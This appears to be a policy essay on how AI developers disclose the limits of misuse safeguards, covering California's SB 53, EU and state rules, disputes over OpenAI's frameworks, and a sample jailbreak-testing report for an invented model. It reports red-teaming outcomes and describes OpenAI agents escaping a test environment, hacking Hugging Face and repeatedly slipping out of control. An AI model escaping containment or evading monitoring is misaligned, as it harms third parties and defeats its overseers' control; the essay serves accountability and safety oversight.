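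A better arrangement would let testers publish their own summary. The developer could ask them to remove technical details but not to change the conclusion. It could quote a verdict only if the tester's own text was public. A second body with suitable clearance could read the full report and confirm that the summary is fair. AISI and its American counterpart could do this for each other, since they already test models together. The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that later readers could check that they had the original.

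Delaying publication would also help. Security researchers commonly give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far that practice suits AI safeguards. A jailbreak may need a longer delay because it is harder to patch fully.

Secrecy about the tests' standards is harder to justify. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release the document or the metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials might reasonably hide the exact questions, since developers could train their models on them. But the public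 can't learn much from hearing that a model has passed if it doesn't know what counts as passing.

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities, and wants public, standardised testing tools. Public tests would let anyone repeat a result, which outsiders often can't do now. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Simula could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, though Anthropic disclosed more about its model comparisons than OpenAI or Google did. But developers can prepare for public tests of safeguards, as they can for FAR.AI's standard, so such tests work best for known attacks. Finding new attacks still takes skilled people with private access and enough time. The Federation of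 American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, which could let them do this work without depending on the developer for their next contract.

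## What the law makes developers disclose

Outside testers can examine a developer's safeguards only if the developer gives them access, but the law now makes developers publish some information. A law that guarded well against false assurance would make developers state the residual misuse risk and show their evidence. It would also let someone independent check that evidence, and it would punish misleading statements. As of December 2026, no law in force does all of this publicly. California makes large developers publish a fair amount but doesn't require a risk estimate. The European Union asks for much more detail, but most of it goes only to the regulator.

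### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and reviewing whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model. The company sets the thresholds and decides what counts as adequate.

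A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, either separately or as part of a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took to follow its framework.

None of this expressly requires a figure for residual risk or for how often the safeguards fail. The company has to summarise the assessments its own framework calls for, so the summary should include an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards if the framework calls for one. If the framework calls only for a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, the company can report just that judgement. A developer could seemingly meet the duty by writing that it assessed biological misuse under its framework, that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the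 risk, and that one outside organisation took part in the testing.

Anthropic published far more than this for Fable 5, and the law probably didn't require much of it. Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for hacking, so the transparency report arguably didn't have to cover the model's cyber safeguards. Even where the duty applies, the provision on outside evaluators covers the extent of their involvement and doesn't expressly require the company to publish their findings.

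Smaller companies have to disclose even less. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish only basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It could release a highly capable open-weight model without summarising any risk assessment.

The law is this light partly because legislators weakened it to reduce opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September. The committee also noted that the bill sets no particular standard for what companies disclose.

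### Which dangers the law covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The biological safeguards on models like Fable 5 are therefore clearly within the law's scope.

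A cyberattack meets the definition only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal jailbreaks a model, gets a working exploit and directs the attack personally, the damage may fall outside the definition, however large it is. Such attacks are among the main dangers that developers' cyber classifiers are meant to reduce.

The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that an answer poses no catastrophic risk under the law. This stops companies from using each other's weak safeguards to excuse their own, at least in deciding which risks count.

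Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A universal jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't appear to count, because the listed incidents mostly involve actual harm, and the exception concerns models that deceive their own developers. Anthropic could therefore learn that someone had broken its biological safeguards, and fix them, without having to tell the state.

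The first serious gap to attract attention concerned internal testing rather than jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, and the company revealed it itself. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considers the omission a mistake.

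### Misleading statements, redactions and fines

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban seems to also cover launch posts and interviews, because it isn't limited to the documents that the law requires.

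A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely calls a safeguard unbreakable without having tested it could still break the law. But if a developer publishes a claim, based on careful red-teaming, that its safeguards stop 99% of biological misuse, and the true figure is 90%, it has probably done nothing illegal, even though ten times as much misuse gets through as readers expect. That seems fair to the developer, but it means the ban covers dishonesty and carelessness and not the false assurance that results from an honest mistake.

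Vague claims are hard to test and to prosecute because they set no limit that the company can be held to.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible way to withhold jailbreak techniques, because readers know that something is missing. Readers get no such notice when a company leaves a test result out of its summary rather than redacting it.

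The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much in about 18 hours. The publicity from a finding that it had misled the public would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Few people can check a company's statements. The law protects certain employees who report violations to the attorney general, but it doesn't require any state agency to test a safeguard or the company to hire an auditor. The public can read the framework and the transparency report, but not the individual incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. From January 2027 the office has to report on incidents each year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

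### Europe, New York and Illinois

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers. Its safeguards must withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin it has allowed, what limitations its safeguards have, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The company must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

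This comes much closer to a statement of residual misuse risk than anything in SB 53. But the public gets only a summary, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know how easily a safeguard can be broken while customers, journalists and officials elsewhere rely on the launch post. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to be frank with the regulator, but this helps others only if the regulator acts on what it learns.

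New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments the next year brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act now mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and code) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
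|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer state residual misuse risk? | Only if its own framework calls for an assessment of it | Yes, in numbers or words | Much as in California |
| Must it show evidence? | Public summary of assessments and results | Detailed report to the regulator | Published framework and report |
| Who can check? | Attorney general, with no required audit | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with no required audit |
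| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force, with fines possible since August | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is €600 million.

Illinois has gone further than the other two states in checking developers' safety practices. Its SB 315 requires an independent third party to audit them, a requirement that Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) described in June as the first of its kind in the country. The governor had not yet signed the bill then, but by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois among the states that had enacted a frontier AI law. The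 audits check whether companies keep their own safety commitments, so a developer could pass even if its commitments were too weak for its model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

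The dispute was about safeguards against misaligned behaviour rather than misuse. Safeguards of this kind are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities, and they would be needed even if no user ever tried a jailbreak. The case still matters for misuse because a developer's promises about classifiers and red-teaming are legally binding in the same way.

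OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring misalignment safeguards before a model with that rating was released, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (working independently for long periods), and that it had clarified this in the report accompanying the model.

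OpenAI didn't believe that the model had such autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

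The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the same report that contained the clarification, describes the High cyber rating as "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who had read the framework as the Midas Project did would have understood this to mean that the misalignment safeguards were on. OpenAI could answer that "associated" covered only the safeguards it thought were required.

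The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no fine, ruling or official finding on the allegation seems to have become public. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards.

SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, so unclear wording makes the duties unclear too. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met the condition OpenAI had read into it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticises this arrangement, arguing that companies grade their own work and also write the standards for it. The reasonableness defence makes this worse, because a company can more easily defend its reading of a promise as reasonable when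 the promise can be read in many ways.

But the Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI's promise was fairly specific, linking a named rating to a named kind of safeguard. If OpenAI had promised only to take appropriate measures, the Midas Project would have had much less to accuse it of. A law that holds companies to whatever they write can therefore encourage them to make fewer specific commitments. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise not to deploy inadequately protected models. Holden Karnofsky gave other reasons for the change, and nothing shows that the law caused it.

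Contract law offers a partial remedy for ambiguous wording, since courts often interpret it against whoever drafted it. If California applied the same rule to safety frameworks, companies would have a reason to clarify their wording before a launch. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. It would help to establish when a clarification counts as a material change.

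A second allegation, in September, was easier to check and more directly about misuse. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU's code singles out the same four risks. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), a Fortune report, found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

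OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. Readers therefore got an assessment for hacking and weapons, but on a different scale from the one promised. The older framework has no category for loss of control, the Midas Project's main concern. A reader can settle this kind of dispute without testing a model, by checking whether the system card includes the promised tier.

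### Suits over deceptive safety statements

States can also sue over misleading safety statements under ordinary consumer-protection law, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Florida filed such a suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe, and assured parents that it was safe for teenagers, while it knew of serious dangers. Four of the ten counts concern deceptive or unfair practices and one alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

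Most of the harms in the complaint involve suicide, addiction and violence by individual users, so the case is unlikely to establish much about safeguards against biological or cyber attack. It could still affect how developers write about those safeguards, because Florida is using an honest caveat as evidence against the company that published it. To show that OpenAI knew of the dangers, the state cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". OpenAI may reply that the caveat shows it hid nothing, but few of the parents who saw its advertisements will have read the report.

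California sued in November over the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Like the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, this case isn't about users who break misuse safeguards, but it shows that a state can treat a statement about safeguards as a deceptive business practice without waiting for a special AI law.

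The case also suggests what an official investigation can uncover. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state complains that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in either suit.

### Three federal proposals

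Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave the checking to independent verification organisations.

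The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards. Of the three, the Act would do the most to stop developers from choosing who checks their safeguards and what counts as a pass. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Fable 5 launched about two months after Anthropic had withheld a similar model, so developers could go through several generations of safeguards in that time.

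The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits an agent that escapes a test environment, but less clearly fits a model that does exactly what a user with a jailbreak asks.

The White House is moving faster than Congress on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditors may publish their findings.

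### Do disclosure duties reward silence?

Critics of the ban on misleading statements worry that it makes companies say less. A company that publishes a precise figure risks being wrong, and it can avoid that risk by not discussing the subject. The use of OpenAI's GPT-4 caveat in Florida partly supports this objection.

SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish the results of their assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. The risk of silence is greater where disclosure is voluntary, as with blog posts, interviews and the details of red-teaming. The defence for reasonable good-faith statements helps there. A developer that reports how many hours its testers spent, what they achieved and how uncertain the result is should be fairly safe from liability, even if somebody breaks the safeguard the next day.

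The fine is also too small to explain much of companies' reluctance to publish specific figures. If a company thought that publishing a figure carried a 5% chance of the full $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $50,000, which is trivial beside the revenue from a major model. For the same reason, the fine does little to deter lying. Companies more plausibly keep quiet because they fear consumer lawsuits and bad publicity, and both risks existed before SB 53.

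Boilerplate is the more likely result, because companies' lawyers can reuse wording that has caused no trouble, as they do with the risk factors in American annual reports. OpenAI kept its phrase about sufficiently minimising risk after SB 53 took effect, so the law evidently didn't force it to be more specific. Companies can still be candid under the law, as Anthropic was when it published the UK AI Security Institute's findings about Fable 5 after the law took effect. But Anthropic had supported the bill and may not be typical.

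SB 53 lets developers choose which facts to disclose. A legislator could make boilerplate harder to write by requiring particular facts, such as whether testers got past the safeguards and how long it took them.

### Compliance as a seal of approval

A developer's compliance with California's AI safety law does not mean that the state has found its models safe. People who hear that a developer complies may assume it does, a mistake similar to that of house buyers who rely on an accredited levee.

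Compliance with a disclosure law is more reassuring when it is harder for developers with weak safeguards to achieve. Suppose 95% of developers with strong safeguards comply with a law like SB 53, and so do 90% of those with weak ones, because they only have to publish a framework and follow it. A reader who thought a company equally likely to have strong or weak safeguards should, after learning that it complies, be only about 51% confident that they are strong. If the law instead required an independent test that 90% of strong safeguards and 40% of weak ones passed, a pass would justify about 69% confidence.

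*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defense of SB 53. It treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, not as a final judgment on whether models are safe. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. The Midas Project's allegations are a small example of this working, because they relied on the frameworks and system cards that the law requires companies to publish.

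So far, though, California relies much more on trust than on verification. The legislature removed the audits, and Singer's group itself concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Until it has one, officials could reduce the risk of false assurance by requiring companies to state, wherever they advertise their compliance, that the state has not tested their safeguards.

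A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would be much stronger evidence than a published framework, but people would also trust it more. If the government approved a model after a short test and someone broke its safeguards a week later, the approval could make false assurance worse. The regulator would then need the power to suspend the licence while it found out how much the jailbreak unlocked.

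## What an honest report of partial protection would contain

Whether or not it has a licence, a developer has to decide what to report about safeguards it knows people can break. A good test of the report's honesty is whether readers who rely on it end up about as confident in the safeguards as the evidence supports, and know what would change that confidence. A report can fail this test even if every sentence is true. It can also fail by frightening readers too much, for instance by describing a jailbreak without mentioning that much weaker models give the same answers.

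Before publishing, a developer could test its summary by asking 30 officials who have read it how long a skilled team would need to break the safeguards, then asking the same question of specialists who have read the full results. If the officials typically answer 500 hours and the specialists 20, the summary is misleading. The developer could also ask the officials what news would make them stop trusting the safeguards. Officials who can't answer trust the safeguards without knowing when that trust would no longer be justified.

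### GovAI's seven recommendations

In June 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The proposal groups seven recommendations under four principles. Results should be comparable across companies (recommendations 1 and 2) and take account of how each company deploys its model (3). Developers should treat safeguards as changing over time (4 and 5) and preserve legitimate scientific use (6 and 7). The benefits and drawbacks below are inferences from the disputes of 2025 and 2026, not GovAI's wording.

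| Recommendation | What it adds | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by biological risk category, with false alarms | Readers can compare companies and see weak categories | Unflattering rankings |
| 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards | Readers can tell a harmful break from a harmless one | Skilled testers' fees, and publicity for their successes |
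| 3. Report on each major deployment configuration | Readers learn which versions have less protection | Repeated tests, and awkward facts about partners' products |
| 4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a capability tier | Outsiders can check whether protection keeps up | Less freedom at the next launch |
| 5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment | Readers know whether an old result still holds | A public record of failures |
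| 6. Offer trusted access to vetted researchers | Honest scientists can get answers that the public can't | Identity checks, and blame if the vetting fails |
| 7. Add oversight wherever trusted access relaxes restrictions | Someone watches the less protected version | Logging and review, which customers may dislike |

Developers could adopt the first recommendation now, since SecureBio offers them BioTIER for testing before release. BioTIER's results suggest that better protection need not inconvenience scientists much. According to SecureBio, when Google's filter made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse more questions, the model still answered as many harmless ones as before. But BioTIER includes no jailbreaks, so developers also need attack tests like those of Timm and colleagues to meet the second recommendation.

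The third could take a lot of expert time. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that an evaluation result describes one system under one procedure. The system includes the model's instructions, settings, tools and safeguards, and changing any of them can change the result. A model on three platforms, with two levels of access and two settings, has 12 configurations. If each needs 40 hours of expert testing, every release would take 480 hours. A developer could reasonably test the least protected public configuration in full and check only the differences in the others, if it tells readers so.

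The fourth recommendation is that developers specify in advance how much extra uplift calls for more protection, even if a model hasn't reached the next capability threshold. A model can become much more dangerous without reaching that threshold, and a developer whose rules change only at thresholds can keep the same safeguards throughout. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Those may have been enough, but under this recommendation the company would have set a limit on extra uplift beforehand.

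Recommendations 6 and 7 mainly concern access, but they also affect what a report has to disclose, because a version for vetted researchers usually lacks some of the safeguards. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose several tiers of access and argue that controlling who gets a tool also makes it possible to oversee how people use it. Marshall and colleagues suggest that models could answer BioTIER's dual-use questions for verified researchers but still refuse the high-risk ones. Biosecurity specialists who need answers to the high-risk questions for testing would go through further vetting.

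The GovAI report acknowledges that its recommendations aren't a complete way to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and sketches a wider framework for doing so.

### Safes rated in minutes

Makers of burglary-resistant safes openly sell products that people can break into. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safes differ in how long a break-in should take, what resources it requires and what evidence it leaves. UL, an American testing organisation, rates them for 15, 30 or 60 minutes. In the 15-minute test, two skilled testers with the manufacturer's drawings try to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches, and the clock runs only while they are using tools (American Security Safes, *A TL Rated Safe Guide*).

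The rating also specifies the type of attack. In UL's (2009) list of classes, TL-15 covers an attack with tools on the door and front face. TRTL-60X6 covers a 60-minute attack with tools and torches on the body of the safe as well. A buyer can compare the rated time with how long guards would take to arrive.

A safe rated at fifteen minutes would probably take most burglars longer to open, because the testers work in conditions that few burglars have. Blaze notes that a US government container rated at zero minutes against forced entry may take an hour or more to open in practice. He also warns that the ratings aren't guaranteed minimums, because someone may invent a better tool. Many strong safes also have locks that a practised person can open without leaving evidence, although the best class of lock should resist an expert for at least 20 hours. Reporting only how long a classifier withstood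 attack is like rating a safe's steel but not its lock, because attackers might instead get past the developer's identity checks or account security.

### Why sunscreen can't be "waterproof"

American sunscreen labels once had much the same problem as safeguard claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to "waterproof" in a 1993 proposal because buyers could think the product worked however long they stayed in the water, as The Tan Sheet's *"Waterproof" Claim in Sunscreens Not Allowed Under TFM* reported. Manufacturers were still using the word in 2011, when FDA's *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing* banned "waterproof", "sweatproof" and "sunblock" as exaggerations that nobody could substantiate.

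Under the 2011 rule, the front of a package of sunscreen labelled water resistant must state how long the product kept its labelled sun protection factor (SPF) in a standard immersion test, either 40 or 80 minutes. The agency had earlier planned to let manufacturers print "very water resistant" on the front and put the time elsewhere, but it changed the plan because swimmers couldn't tell from the phrase how long they could safely stay in. Readers likewise can't tell from a phrase like "our most robust safeguards yet" how long an AI developer's safeguards would hold against misuse.

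The rule also addresses risk compensation. Manufacturers of some sunscreens may claim that the product reduces the risk of skin cancer, but only in a sentence that also mentions other protection, such as limiting time in the sun. FDA explained that sunscreen alone had not been shown to reduce the risk if people responded by staying out longer or wearing less clothing. AI developers could similarly name the other measures that a claim depends on, such as account monitoring or the screening of DNA orders.

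A true warning can also mislead. The agency dropped the proposed line "No UVA protection" partly because shoppers who noticed "UVA" might think the product protected against it. It also did not let disclaimers justify claims that lacked evidence. Likewise, a footnote about jailbreaks can't make "safe for general use" acceptable if the tests don't support it.

### Where the comparisons fail

A developer also has to report how quickly it detects and repairs a break in its safeguards, because people can share a jailbreak. If someone spends 30 hours on a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the effort comes to less than two minutes per person. Repair speed matters less for safes because a burglar has to attack each one separately. Opening 1,000 safes that each resist for 30 minutes takes 500 hours.

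Safeguards are also harder to rate than safes or sunscreen. Sunscreen is the simplest to test because nobody is trying to find gaps in it, and a safe's steel stays the same after the sale, but a model's safeguards can change overnight. The developer can repair every hosted copy at once, but a test result can also go out of date without users noticing, so a safeguard report needs an expiry date.

### A sample report

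The page below is for Tern 2, an invented model. A "break" means finding one technique that gets answers to at least half of 60 dangerous biology requests.

| Tern 2: biological safeguards | Tested August 2026. Expires December 1, 2026, or when the safeguards change |
|---|---|
| Harms covered | Help with making or spreading biological weapons |
| Harms excluded | Chemical weapons, hacking and all other misuse; single textbook facts |
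| Attacker assumed | One to five people with up to $50,000 and three months; not states, insiders or anyone with a stolen copy |
| Novices using public techniques | 12 people spent 40 hours each; none succeeded |
| Skilled jailbreakers | 8 people spent up to 60 hours each; three succeeded, after 31, 44 and 52 hours. Cost at $100 an hour: $3,100 to $5,200 for each of the three, or about $14,000 per break counting everyone's time |
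| Expert teams with automated tools | Two teams of three both succeeded, after 9 and 16 hours, at a cost of about $6,000 and $11,000 |
| Harmful requests answered | 1 of 60 when asked directly; 41 of 60 (68%) after the best break, with answers about 80% as useful as the unprotected model's |
| Detection | In 10 staged attacks, staff suspended the account within a day in seven cases and within three days in two more; they missed one |
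| False alarms | The classifier blocks 31 of 1,000 harmless biology questions |
| Where safeguards are missing | 140 vetted research organisations use the model without the classifier, and staff review their logs. One cloud partner has the classifier but no account monitoring |
| Other available models | The skilled testers broke one leading rival sooner and could not break another. One open-weight model answers 55 of the 60 requests directly, about half as usefully |
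| Remaining risk | Novices are unlikely to get sustained help unless someone shares a working technique. A skilled person working full time for two weeks has about a 40% chance of a break (plausible range 10% to 80%). An expert team would probably need only days. A break would save trained people time but probably would not replace laboratory skill. Nobody knows how many people will try |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The developer will switch off public biology answers within 24 hours if a public technique still works three days after discovery, if an expert team achieves a break in under four hours, or if credible evidence links the model to an attack |
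| Who checked | An outside company chose the testers and approved this page |

Readers can combine the rows to see that monitoring would sometimes catch an expert team only after it had its answers, since the teams needed 9 and 16 hours and staff often took up to a day to suspend an account. The safeguards mainly restrict the help that Tern 2 can give beyond what the open-weight model already offers. A developer could add more detail by including effort curves for each tester in an appendix.

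Tern 2 refuses 59 of the 60 direct requests, or 98%. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused bioweapons requests at the same rate. Muse Spark may be far harder to break than Tern 2, but the refusal rates don't show whether it is.

The launch post for Tern 2 might have contained this sentence:

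"Tern 2 has our strongest biological safeguards yet, which sufficiently minimise the risk of misuse."

With the sample report to draw on, the developer could write this instead:

"In tests this August, novices using public techniques could not get sustained help with biological weapons from Tern 2. But three of eight skilled testers got it within 60 hours, and two expert teams got it within 16 hours. The safeguards don't cover chemical weapons or hacking. We will switch off biology answers if a public technique still works after three days."

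The new version is about four times as long. It leaves out the vetted organisations and the rival models, which are on the full page. But it gives readers a fair idea of who can break the safeguards, and a piece of news to watch for.

### Details that help attackers

Developers can object that a page like this helps attackers. Locksmiths made a similar complaint about Blaze's paper, which infuriated them, according to Schneier's *Safecracking* (2005). Schneier thought secrecy was open to reasonable debate but defended the paper's value. Blaze writes that secrecy makes it hard for buyers to judge whether a safe is good enough, so they mostly have to rely on the industry.

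Most of the figures for Tern 2 reveal no technique, but a few would help an attacker. The row about the cloud partner shows where there is less monitoring, and the detection times suggest how long someone could work before being detected. Some safeguards also work only while users are unaware of them. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes a proposed safeguard that quietly gives a suspected attacker slower or worse answers, and announcing when it switches on would defeat its purpose.

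The developer can handle these cases without hiding the overall result. It could delay the row about the cloud partner until the partner adds monitoring, up to a fixed limit of, say, 90 days. In the meantime, it would state that one configuration has a serious gap. It could give the detection time as "usually within three days". It could put techniques, alarm settings and the weakest biology topics in a confidential annex for government testers or an auditor. The industry is already considering different levels of disclosure, as in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

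A developer can also easily hide bad news in a confidential annex. To prevent this, a specialist could read the public page, write down an estimate of how long the safeguards would last, and then read the annex. If the annex changes the estimate much, the developer would have to rewrite the public page.

General weaknesses do not need such protection. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, published a limitation beside each kind of safeguard in its taxonomy and acknowledged that the safeguards' effectiveness can vary widely.

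### The penalty for candour

A developer that published the Tern 2 page would probably see the headline "Experts break AI's bioweapon safeguards in nine hours", while a rival that wrote only "robust safeguards" would get no such coverage. This has already happened on a smaller scale. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more than their rivals, and *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* used those disclosures to conclude that the two companies' evidence fell short of a full safety case. Florida later used OpenAI's caveat against it in court.

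In theory, readers could remove the penalty by drawing conclusions from silence. Suppose four developers' safeguards would take experts 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours to break, and readers assume that each silent developer's safeguards are average among those of the silent developers. If all four are silent, readers assume 37.5 hours, so the developers at 40 and 80 do better by publishing. The average for the other two is then 15, so the developer at 20 publishes as well. Only the developer at 10 stays silent, and readers can infer that its safeguards are the weakest.

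This fails in practice because few people notice what a report leaves out. A standard form would help by showing missing information as a blank. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did this for tests of dangerous capabilities by checking three developers' reports against STREAM, a published list of reporting criteria. A similar list for safeguards would let journalists print "not reported" beside a company's name. Governments that buy AI systems could treat a blank as the worst possible result.

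A developer that fills in a voluntary form may still lose customers to one that advertises more confidently. Before 2012, a sunscreen labelled "40 minutes" could sit on the shelf beside one labelled "waterproof". The agency's objections in 1993 didn't solve this, but a binding rule requiring everyone to use the same wording could. Even with a binding rule, FDA (2012) had to postpone compliance for most products by six months to avoid a shortage. AI developers would need less time to change a web page than sunscreen makers needed to change their labels, but running the tests might take as long.

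Legislators could also protect candid developers from lawsuits by providing that a limitation disclosed prominently in the standard form can't by itself serve as evidence that the company deceived the public. The protection shouldn't extend to a launch post that contradicts the form, or companies could disclose a limitation there and still advertise the opposite.

### Ranges instead of false precision

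The 40% chance in the sample report comes from eight people who together spent 427 hours and achieved three breaks, or about one every 142 hours. If breaks come at a constant rate, someone who works for 80 hours has a 43% chance of at least one. But because there were only three breaks, the data are compatible with a chance anywhere from about 11% to 81%. A report that printed only "43%" would fail the honesty test, because readers would be far too sure of it. The zero for novices is no more certain, since 480 hours without a break are compatible with a rate as high as one every 160 hours.

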